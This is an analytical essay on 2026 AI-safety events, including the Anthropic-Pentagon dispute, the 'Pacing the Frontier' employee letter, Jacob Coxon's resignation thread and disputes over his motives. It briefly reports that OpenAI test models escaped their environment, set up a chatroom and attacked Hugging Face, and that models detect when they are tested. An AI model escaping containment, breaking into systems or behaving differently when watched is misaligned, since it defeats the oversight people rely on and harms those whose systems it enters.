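Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use its models. The company refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people at two of Anthropic's competitors urged their own companies to resist similar pressure, under the slogan "We Will Not Be Divided". The letter presented the dispute as one of principle, and its signatories were credible because they had no obvious interest in helping Anthropic.

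OpenAI had made its own agreement with the Pentagon, and some of its staff criticised it on X. According to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, the research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote in a post with nearly 500,000 views that he did not think the deal was worth it. Leo Gao, who works on alignment, said more specifically that OpenAI had agreed to "any lawful purpose" and then added "window dressing" to make the terms look stricter. Readers could check his claim, since a contract that allows every lawful use sets no limits beyond the law.

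People could also see the refusal as marketing, since Anthropic sells itself as the careful company and a public quarrel with the Pentagon promoted that image. But losing government business is an expensive way to advertise, and a company can believe in a principle that also helps its image. There was also some basis for a partisan reading, because Sacks had attacked Anthropic from inside the Trump administration months before. People who already saw the company as an opponent of the president could treat the designation as deserved or as revenge, depending on their politics.

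These readings are all about why Anthropic refused, and they don't help answer the harder question of whether a company's contract, a general's judgement or an act of Congress should determine when a machine may kill someone without a human's approval.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Allwork.Space, reported more than 1,100 signatories, and there were 1,224 by the next day.

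The statement warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that capabilities could then grow too fast for people to understand or control. It said competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause, with a third party to verify that everyone complied.

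The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. By contrast, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter two years earlier did so anonymously. But signing the two letters carried different risks, because the earlier one accused companies of silencing their staff, while the later one blamed a race in which every company could see itself as trapped.

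Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough count from the first evening, when 546 people at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its DeepMind unit had signed. Those counts were equal to 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. The figures don't show that the other 90% or more disagreed, since the employee totals include sales staff and people who may never have seen the letter. They also don't show what share of the researchers signed, which would be more useful to know.

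The letter's wording was deliberately vague. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, complained that "address emerging risks" could mean dealing with models that break out of tests or preventing machines from replacing people altogether. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was as ambiguous as possible, but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. The vagueness let people who disagreed about extinction sign the same letter, but it also meant the public could not learn from it how likely the signatories thought extinction was. Critics on the opposite side saw even preparation as a step towards international tyranny, although the letter proposed no treaty or limit.

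### One voice or a thousand

Sharma's post had more than a million views, but its reach can't be fairly compared with the letter's, because the letter was on its own website and hundreds of signatories shared it in separate posts. The responses are easier to compare. Sharma's readers tried to work out what he had seen and joked about his poetry. Reports on the letter mostly explained the request and why the signatories thought no company could slow down alone. The letter was harder to frame around personality because 1,200 signatures are hard to attribute to one person's disappointment or religious beliefs.

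The letter also had a chief executive's signature and two companies' approval, and it followed an alarming incident the week before. A group of junior employees would have lacked these advantages. Individual fame helped too. An OpenAI employee known on X as roon said he had signed under his real name, but that the organisers decided it would be "cooler" to list him as roon.

A personal statement can say more about safety than a collective one. Hitzig, writing alone, explained a particular danger and how to reduce it, whereas the employees' letter asked Washington to help build tools for slowing AI development but described none of them. The letter's main contribution to public debate was the word "pace", which sounded less drastic than "pause". On 4 September, within six weeks of the employees' letter, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws adopted the word in a letter published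 by the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and called on the companies to agree on a framework immediately.

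## September 2026: why Jacob Coxon's resignation post spread so far

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons that evening in seven posts on X. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge body of text. The opening post had 169 million views within five days. Jan Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma's drew about 1 million in February 2026.

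### The seven posts

CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reproduced nearly all of the thread, in which Coxon made these claims:

1. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither was "acting responsibly". Both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".
2. People should not underestimate the technology. AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything", transform any field overnight and gain real power and resources.
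3. The people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This was no marketing stunt, and senior people who chose sensible-sounding words for the press admitted to fear in private.
4. Many at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.
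5. Entering the "endgame" of this race was a "hubristic gamble" that should not begin in "a private company's Slack" (a workplace chat program). Anyone rushing to solve alignment in time should first be extraordinarily confident that there was no better course.
6. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements on pace between US companies more realistic. But the world was not on track to prevent a global race, and stopping one might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".
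7. AI researchers should ask themselves whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without rigorously understanding its mind, and whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

Coxon was in a better position to know about some of these things than about others. He could report what colleagues told him in private, and they could contradict him if he was wrong. His view of what AI will soon be able to do is a forecast. Whether a private company should make such a decision is a political question, and neither a pretraining researcher nor a chief executive has special authority on it.

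None of the seven claims is about a skipped test or a broken rule. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would eventually force a company to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, writes that Coxon did not call the safety work fake, but thought it was not enough to withstand the pressure. "Neither company is acting responsibly" therefore seems to mean that joining the race is itself irresponsible. Someone who thinks a careful company should stay in the race could accept everything Coxon reported and still reject that sentence.

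Coxon also gave Axios a more concrete reason to worry about oversight, saying that models now detect when people are testing them and that this had become "just a daily fact" of working with them. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test may behave differently elsewhere, so a good test result is less reassuring.

### What his colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Hubinger replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, based on the times encoded in the X posts' ID numbers.

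Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, posted his own thread about six hours after Coxon's and said he was speaking for himself. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his view that a catastrophe could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports his more technical claim that existing methods can "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but cannot reliably align them. People can debate that claim with evidence, which is hard to do with a probability of extinction.

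*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: "This is a time that calls for extreme caution." Two members of OpenAI's safety staff said, in a personal capacity, that the companies should slow down.

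Hubinger and Marks clearly confirmed Coxon's report of what people at the companies believe, and Marks gave much the same explanation of why they carry on. But in the words reporters quoted, neither endorsed the charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and Hubinger's "trying its best" suggests disagreement with it. Pachocki's sentence is compatible with almost any position, but paddo still lists him with the three Anthropic researchers as people who turned "a resignation into a disclosure".

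Confirming that people hold a belief also doesn't show that it is true. Axios thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. Their early access is a good reason to listen to them on how fast AI is improving, but a weaker reason to trust their estimates of the chance that anyone will control a system that does not exist yet. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, agreed that a substantial group at the leading companies shares Coxon's views, but thought that working in such a company distorts people's judgement. He considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he took biological risks and AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously.

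### How "the next decade" became "this decade"

Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade" without giving a probability, while Hubinger gave one for the next ten years, which run to September 2036. Several writers merged the two claims. Axios opened its report with three researchers warning that AI "could destroy humans this decade", although it quoted Hubinger accurately a few lines later. paddo's summary says Hubinger put extinction "at over 10% this decade", though the same page also quotes him correctly. Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives* left out the period and said Hubinger had "previously" made the estimate, which made his reply to Coxon look like earlier, independent support.

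Shortening the period from ten years to the end of 2030 more than doubles the yearly risk implied by a 10% estimate. If the risk is exactly 10% over ten years and the same every year, it is about 1% a year, or about 4.4% by the end of 2030. To reach 10% by the end of 2030, it would have to be about 2.4% a year. This calculation illustrates how much the meaning changed, but it doesn't show what Hubinger believes about any given year, because he did not say that the risk was even across the years, and "more than 10%" only sets a minimum.

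Stanciuc stressed that the figure is a personal estimate, not a measurement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds. If he is right, an estimate like Hubinger's includes a guess about how companies and governments will behave, so two people who agree about the technology could still give very different numbers.

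### Amodei agreed about the danger

According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. The day before, Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must improve its models more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons, both of which also come up in Coxon's thread. The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and that progress had been drastically faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with a similar lack of alignment could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and he thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions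 of dollars.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

- Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would need government support because they are legally difficult.
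- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary. This difference is easy to exaggerate, because Coxon did not call for an immediate ban and welcomed the prospect of agreements between US companies, which are part of Amodei's plan. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause if several leading labs in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. A ban meant to prevent a global race would presumably need similar terms.

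Their deeper disagreement is about what a company should do while no such agreement exists. Amodei would keep building carefully, because he thinks that otherwise the world loses the benefits of AI or authoritarian states get it first. Coxon described this reasoning in his fourth post and resigned over it. They also differ on who should decide. The evaluators in Amodei's first step would check, report and help to assess, but that would not give them the power to stop a training run.

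The value of a slowdown also depends on how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei thought even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to learn much from. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argued that many years of slowdown are necessary, and that the US lead over China is far too short for America to provide them alone. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. A slowdown by American companies could achieve a lot if Amodei is right about the time required, but it would mostly postpone the problem if Lifland is right.

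Lifland also quotes Amodei's November statement that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". "Undesirable" is hard to reconcile with June's conditional support for a pause. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was too harsh even in September, given the commitment to evaluators. In November Amodei also revealed a delay in training at Anthropic, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the principles Amodei proposed for legislation, which include a speed limit on AI's self-improvement. A legal speed limit would take part of the decision away from private companies,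 as Coxon wanted. None of this proves that the thread changed Amodei's mind, since he wrote that he had become convinced over several months.

### Counting the views

Reported view counts for the post differ because they were taken on different days. Axios reported more than 115 million views on 9 September, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 150 million on the 10th. Copies of the post in two newsletters show 167 million on the 12th, in Geudens (2026), *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*, and 169 million on the 15th, in Osterhout (2026), *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*. Growth had nearly stopped by the 13th, when paddo had already found 169 million.

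All these figures are for the first post. It contains "gambling with our lives", but not the claim about the end of the decade, the explanation of why Anthropic's staff carry on, or the possible ban. It is unknown how many people read as far as the sixth post. Fortune's reporter complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Coxon did offer remedies, but they were for companies, governments and researchers, and someone who saw only the first post would not have known about them.

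Lichtenberg supplied the figures for Leike and Sharma. He also gave Sharma's reposts after 48 hours, which allows a rough comparison:

| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 6.1 million | About 1 million | 169 million |
| Reposts | Not reported | About 5,000 | About 164,000 |
| Reposts per 1,000 views | Unknown | 5 | 1 |

Sharma's post got about 5,000 reposts from 1 million views (0.5%), while Coxon's got 164,000 from 169 million (0.097%), so Sharma's repost rate was about five times as high. This is consistent with Coxon's post reaching far beyond people with a strong interest in the subject, since an AI researcher's followers are more likely to repost him than strangers who see his post in their feeds. The difference does not show that Coxon was less persuasive. Repeat views also lower the rate, because someone who sees a post six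 times adds six views but will normally repost it only once. The comparison is rough, too, because Sharma's figures are rounded and cover two days, while Coxon's cover nearly five.

Lichtenberg counted views as users when he wrote that "over 100 million accounts on X" were showing that the public was ready to discuss extinction. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, went further, saying the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. If the average account saw the post twice, 169 million views would mean about 85 million accounts, and if it saw the post four times, about 42 million. X has not published the real average, and the number of views doesn't show how many people agreed with the post.

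### Why this post and not the others

paddo's explanation is that current employees confirmed what Coxon had written, whereas earlier resignations had met with silence. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also found the replies more shocking than the resignation. But the claim about silence is wrong in Leike's case, because Altman publicly replied that he was right. Altman had only agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do, though, which was far less startling than a senior safety researcher giving odds on extinction.

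Hubinger replied early enough to have greatly increased the post's spread, but confirming that he did would require hourly view counts. If the post was already spreading rapidly in the 83 minutes before he replied, its reach may have been part of the reason he did. Amodei responded too late to explain much of the spread. Three days before he published his essay, the post already had at least 115 million of its eventual 169 million views, or 68%.

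The summer's incidents may have made people more willing to listen. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models they were testing had escaped and got into real computer systems without permission. Harici reports that OpenAI's models had set up their own chatroom and used it to get onto the internet, and that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. Mowshowitz observed in *The Pacing of the Frontier* in August that many people had grown far more alarmed as they learned the details. Lambert compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which had dried out by September. Neither Leike nor Sharma could point to anything similar. The incidents are probably a large part of why the post spread, but they would have helped any warning after July, so they don't explain why Coxon's in particular spread so far.

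Lichtenberg emphasised opposition to data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. Three organisations that track opinion found that the public had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. The timing is consistent with Lichtenberg's explanation, but Lichtenberg had no evidence that the people who shared Coxon's thread objected to data centres. People can oppose data centres because of electricity prices without thinking that AI will kill anyone. A better test would be whether the thread spread further in places with a dispute over a data centre.

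Coxon had also arranged for the Wall Street Journal to publish an exclusive story, which appeared 18 minutes before the thread. That surely helped in the first hour. But Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in a New York Times essay, and it had nothing like this effect, so a major newspaper's help is not enough on its own. Lambert thought nobody involved, including Coxon, had known the thread would spread so far.

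All of these conditions were present on the same evening, and three resignation posts are too few to show how much each condition contributed.

### What feed ranking can explain

X's feed favours posts that users are likely to engage with, so early reposts and angry replies can bring a post to strangers, who may repost or reply in turn. This can turn a small early advantage into an enormous one. X published the code for its feed in January, and a similar system was probably ranking Sharma's post in February. Ranking alone may therefore not explain why Coxon's thread spread further than Sharma's post, though it may have amplified the effect of whatever made the thread different.

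The best evidence about feed ranking comes from experiments that assign users to different feeds at random, so that the groups are alike on average. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) summarises two. The first, on Twitter, found that the personalised timeline gave right-leaning political content an advantage in six of the seven countries studied (Huszár et al., 2022). The second took place on Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, around the 2024 US presidential election. Feeds ranked by engagement amplified contentious political content, increased moral outrage and made users worse at judging what others consider normal. Users with chronological feeds saw much less toxic content and enjoyed the platform about as much.

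The Bluesky result suggests that ranking by engagement would help spread a post accusing companies of gambling with people's lives. But neither experiment tested posts about AI, and X's current system may behave differently from Bluesky's or Twitter's before 2022.

Bose's own study of AI posts on X was observational. He compared 96 posts from two groups of ten prominent accounts. One group consisted mainly of executives, investors and researchers who stress AI's benefits for work, and the other of journalists and critics who stress job losses. On average, the first group's posts scored 3.12 times as high on a combined measure of likes, reposts and quotes. Bose reports that the ratio was still 2.69 after adjusting for follower counts. Posts he found by keyword showed no significant difference, and neither did posts on Reddit.

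Bose adjusted for followers by dividing each score by the logarithm of the follower count, but this adjustment is too weak to support much of a conclusion. The first group averaged 6.7 million followers and the second 725,000, yet the logarithms of those numbers differ by only about 17%. Dividing by the follower count itself reverses the result, giving the critics roughly three times as much engagement per follower. The study shows that famous accounts get a bigger response, but it can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of fame.

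To learn how X's ranking affected the reach of Coxon's post, researchers would need X's records of what share of its views came from people who did not follow him, and how that share changed after Hubinger replied. Luck may also have mattered. Lichtenberg points out that a post can start a mass shift because of when the algorithm picked it up or which accounts shared it first, even though an almost identical earlier post drew little attention.

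### Three kinds of cascade

Lichtenberg and paddo both wrote about cascades, in which people's reactions set off more reactions, but they meant different kinds. How much weight the resulting agreement deserves depends on the kind of cascade.

In an information cascade, people decide one after another, and at some point it becomes rational for them to copy the earlier choices and ignore what they found out themselves. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each person studies it privately and reaches the right answer 70% of the time. They then announce their verdicts in turn, having heard the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own finding.

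Ana finds the warning sound and says so. Ben also finds it sound and says so. Carla finds it unsound, but she can infer that Ana and Ben both found the opposite. Her finding is as reliable as either of theirs, so it cancels out one of them and leaves one in favour. In numbers, the odds that the warning is sound are

(0.7 ÷ 0.3)² × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) = 7 to 3,

or 70%. Carla should therefore call the warning sound, against her own finding.

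Dan, who speaks next, learns nothing from Carla, because she would have called the warning sound whatever she had found. He and everyone after him are in the same position she was, so a thousand people could end up agreeing based on two findings. Ana and Ben will both be wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both right 49% of the time, so when their verdicts match, they are wrong in 9 cases out of 58, or about 16%. If 101 people had each announced their own finding instead, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

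This might describe someone who doubted Coxon but shared the thread because so many others took it seriously. It does not describe Hubinger or Marks well, since they know the research firsthand and did not need to infer anything from Coxon's post. Unlike the judgements in the example, though, theirs are not independent, because they work at the same company and discuss the same evidence.

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "availability cascade" for a process in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep encountering it, and then repeat it to others. Lichtenberg points out that this can happen to a true warning as easily as to a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no reason to believe him more than Sharma, or to dismiss him as the subject of a panic.

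In a preference cascade, people who have kept a view private start to voice it once they see others do so. paddo credits Mowshowitz with applying the term to the replies from Anthropic and OpenAI, and it fits them better than the other two do. Coxon had written that his colleagues were more frightened than they admitted, and within hours some of them were describing their fears publicly. But much of this was already public. Leaders of both companies had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, and more than 1,200 employees had signed the July letter on pacing. The replies mainly added blunter language and a number.

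If the replies were a preference cascade, they revealed beliefs people already held. An availability cascade would have given the audience new beliefs, and an information cascade would have hidden doubts people still had. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know what the same people thought before 8 September and what they would say anonymously afterwards.

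## September to December 2026: the argument over Coxon's motives and later departures

Critics began to question Jacob Coxon's motives almost as soon as his resignation thread spread. On 10 September, two days after Coxon posted it, Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, on the conservative site Townhall, that the story had become "a lot more complicated". Over the next two weeks, people said that Coxon had barely worked at Anthropic, that he had arranged press coverage in advance, and that a public relations firm had helped him. Some said that wealthy funders of AI safety were behind him, or that his warning was good marketing for the industry. These claims often appeared together, but some have much better evidence than others, and some would matter more than others if true.

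### How long Coxon worked at Anthropic

Reports of Coxon's time at Anthropic range from six weeks to three years. The three-year figure is a misreading by Fortune, whose headline referred to what he saw in "3 years of working at the lab". Coxon had written that he spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, said he was at Anthropic for about six weeks "or at most a few months", and linked to a post by Ed Zitron, a writer known for criticising the AI industry. Axios, which interviewed Coxon, reported four months.

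Coxon probably spent four months at Anthropic, which fits the looser half of Tenbarge's estimate. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon told Axios he left two months before his stock options would have vested, or become his to keep. A four-month stay would put the vesting date six months after he started, a more usual interval than the three and a half months or so implied by a six-week stay. If there was no gap between the two jobs, he had spent about 32 of his 36 months at OpenAI.

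Coxon spent only four months at Anthropic, too little time to see much of how it makes decisions. This weakens his charge that the company is acting irresponsibly, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety. His short time there does not weaken what he wrote about OpenAI. It also does not weaken his report that Anthropic's staff fear extinction, because colleagues who lead research teams there confirmed it.

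Coxon gave up options, which is some evidence that he was sincere. It is not conclusive, because someone who expected to gain from fame might accept the same loss.

### An exclusive, a public relations firm and fake supporters

The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, so he had clearly planned the announcement. MindStudio's *The Anthropic Whistleblower Post* lists the timing among its reasons for suspicion. But sources often give reporters a story early under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, so that reporters can check the facts and ask the company for comment. Readers who thought the thread was a spontaneous outburst were wrong, but the planning has no bearing on whether Coxon's claims are true.

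Professional publicity raises a different problem, because the audience may not know who is helping the speaker or who is paying. On 24 September Pirate Wires, an online technology publication, reported that a public relations firm had helped Coxon, who had told Fox News that no third party was involved. The next day Smith (2026) retold the report for the conservative site RedState in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*.

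Coxon's denial hurts his credibility more than his use of the firm does. Companies employ people to handle the press, and a 27-year-old who is about to criticise two of them has good reason to want similar help. But if the firm was already working with him on the announcement when he denied it, he knowingly misled viewers about something they could not check. Readers would then have reason to want confirmation of anything else he reported from private conversations. They already had some, because his colleagues had described their fears under their own names. If the firm only handled interview requests after the thread had spread, his denial could have been accurate about the thread.

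Publicity aside, RedState's quotation marks around "whistleblower" are fair because the word usually means someone who exposes wrongdoing, and Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any rule.

Some people went further and called the response to the thread astroturf, meaning fake grassroots support. Obsolete replied that if such a campaign could get more than 100 million views in a day, "the AI industry would have a much better image". This is a good argument about the scale of the response, but it doesn't rule out an organised launch that then spread on its own, which is roughly what the Journal's story suggests.

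Obsolete also gave examples of paid and fake support from the other side of the debate. In May the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals, such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. The client was Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want to regulate AI. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project later connected the nonprofit to two X accounts that appeared to oppose each other, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second posted a picture of an assault rifle and predicted an AI apocalypse within a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave Leading the Future $25 million, but OpenAI says he did so in a personal capacity and that the company does not direct the group.

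This doesn't clear Coxon, but it does show what evidence of fake support looks like: concealed payments, or accounts run by someone other than their apparent owner. Coxon and the colleagues who backed him up posted under their own names.

### The funders

MindStudio's article has the most detailed version of the claim about funders. It reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode reposted the thread about six minutes after it appeared. Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reposted it after about ten minutes, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network also shared it within minutes. An employee of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, followed after 27 minutes. The article traces funding for Encode, the AI Futures Project and an affiliate of Wildeford's group to Jaan Tallinn. It adds that in 2022 Coxon reportedly received a scholarship funded by Good Ventures,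 Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic.

Much of this may be accurate, although the article attributes a lot of it to an unspecified "discussion". Calvin reposted the thread six minutes after it appeared, but 24 minutes after the Journal broke the news. He could have read the Journal's story and looked for Coxon's account without anyone warning him, or he could have known in advance. MindStudio accepts that a close community that reacts quickly to news would be expected to produce the same pattern.

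MindStudio has no evidence that anyone paid for the thread, and a grant to an organisation is not a payment for what one of its staff reposts. If a funder had commissioned the thread or approved its wording, readers should have been told. Coxon received the scholarship before his three years in the industry. It suggests that he already spent time among people who worry about AI, which is a common reason for applying for such money.

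The theory also has to explain why donors who have invested in Anthropic would pay to have someone accuse it of gambling with people's lives. MindStudio suggests that they might want influence over a new regulator. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill to create a federal AI agency with an advisory board, and MindStudio suggests that people from the funded groups could end up advising the agency. That is possible, but the bill would also ban superintelligence, which would threaten the value of the donors' shares. A simpler explanation is that the donors believe the warnings they fund.

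MindStudio's article shows how errors get into quickly produced commentary. The company sells tools for building AI agents, and advertisements for one of them interrupt the text. The article calls Coxon "Jacob Kaczynski" throughout, giving him the surname of the Unabomber, who killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology. It also reports him as saying that neither company understands the risks. He had written almost the opposite about Anthropic, that people there understood what was at stake and were racing anyway. Most readers who had seen the thread would notice the wrong name, but the misreported claim is harder to spot. It also matters more, because better training could help people who don't understand the risks but would not stop companies from racing.

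### Whether the warning was marketing

Tenbarge calls apocalyptic predictions a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and influence regulation. The criticism has some merit because, as Bristow and colleagues noted, such predictions can make a product sound powerful and may lead to rules that burden smaller competitors. Coxon had expected the accusation and wrote in his thread, "This is not a marketing stunt."

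Coxon's denial is weak evidence on its own, since a marketer would say the same. His criticism and his proposal are stronger evidence, because a company trying to impress its customers would hardly want a departing employee to call it irresponsible and suggest a temporary ban on improving its products. He also gave up stock that would have gained value if the marketing had worked.

A sincere warning can still help a company. The replies from Anthropic's staff may have strengthened its reputation for being frank about danger, whatever Coxon intended. Researchers could look for this effect by checking whether Anthropic gained more customers than its competitors after the thread, but even a clear gain would not show that the warning was false.

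Tenbarge also writes that such predictions rest on "literally nothing". That was too strong after July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A break-in is far from human extinction, but it is evidence that developers can lose control of their systems. She is more convincing about the audience. When she shared a sceptical thread on Instagram, she got many messages from anxious people and from others who could not see why an industry would say it was working towards human extinction. She would rather they paid attention to the harm AI already does, such as pollution and fake nude images.

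### What the argument about motives displaced

Whether Coxon was right was a separate question from what motivated him. Nathan Lambert disputed the forecast of extinction but defended Coxon's good faith.

Others criticised the thread's content rather than its author. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, found it vague and wanted screenshots, emails or examples of leaders ignoring warning signs. She quoted Lorenz, who had accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Lorenz had also exposed the industry's paid influencers, so her criticism is hard to dismiss as partisan. Asking for documents is reasonable where Coxon accuses companies of irresponsibility, but it makes less sense for his forecast, because an email from 2026 can't show what AI will be able to do in 2030.

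The question of whether recursive self-improvement is near got less attention. The answer depends on how much of their research AI companies have handed to AI systems and whether progress speeds up as they hand over more, not on Coxon's length of service. The companies have the best records of their own research and progress, and reporters could have asked Anthropic for the figures behind Dario Amodei's statement that progress had sped up.

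Another question was whether any company has an adequate safety plan. Stanciuc put Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet in the summary of her article. The admission was arguably more important than his estimate of the risk of extinction, because it concerned the present and came from the person who leads the relevant work. A reporter could also follow it up by asking OpenAI and Google whether they had a plan and who had reviewed it.

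The thread also raised the possibility of a pause. To enforce one, inspectors would need to detect large training runs that a company or government wanted to hide. The biggest runs need huge data centres, which are hard to conceal. But if AI systems are improving the software, capabilities could rise on chips a company already has, and inspectors would then need to see what its staff and models were doing. This is one reason outside access to the companies matters so much.

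paddo argued that because Amodei agreed with Coxon, "the disagreement was never about the facts". That is nearly true of those two, but not of the wider argument. Lambert's objection to the forecast was about facts, and so, in part, was Eli Lifland's disagreement with Amodei over how long a slowdown would need to last.

The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon would testify to the New York City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of some of the biggest AI companies. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited him while members considered a package of AI bills. The hearing would let the council question Coxon and the companies together, although a city cannot enforce an international pause.

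### Robinson's resignation and the three firings

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. David Robinson resigned from the company in early October. He chose to leave, so his exit is not evidence about why OpenAI dismissed the other three, though a count of that month's departures would include all four.

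On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to carry out an independent audit, and Korbak was its technical contact inside the company. The three credit Wang, a programme manager, with coining the term "pacing", which the July letter from AI company employees made popular.

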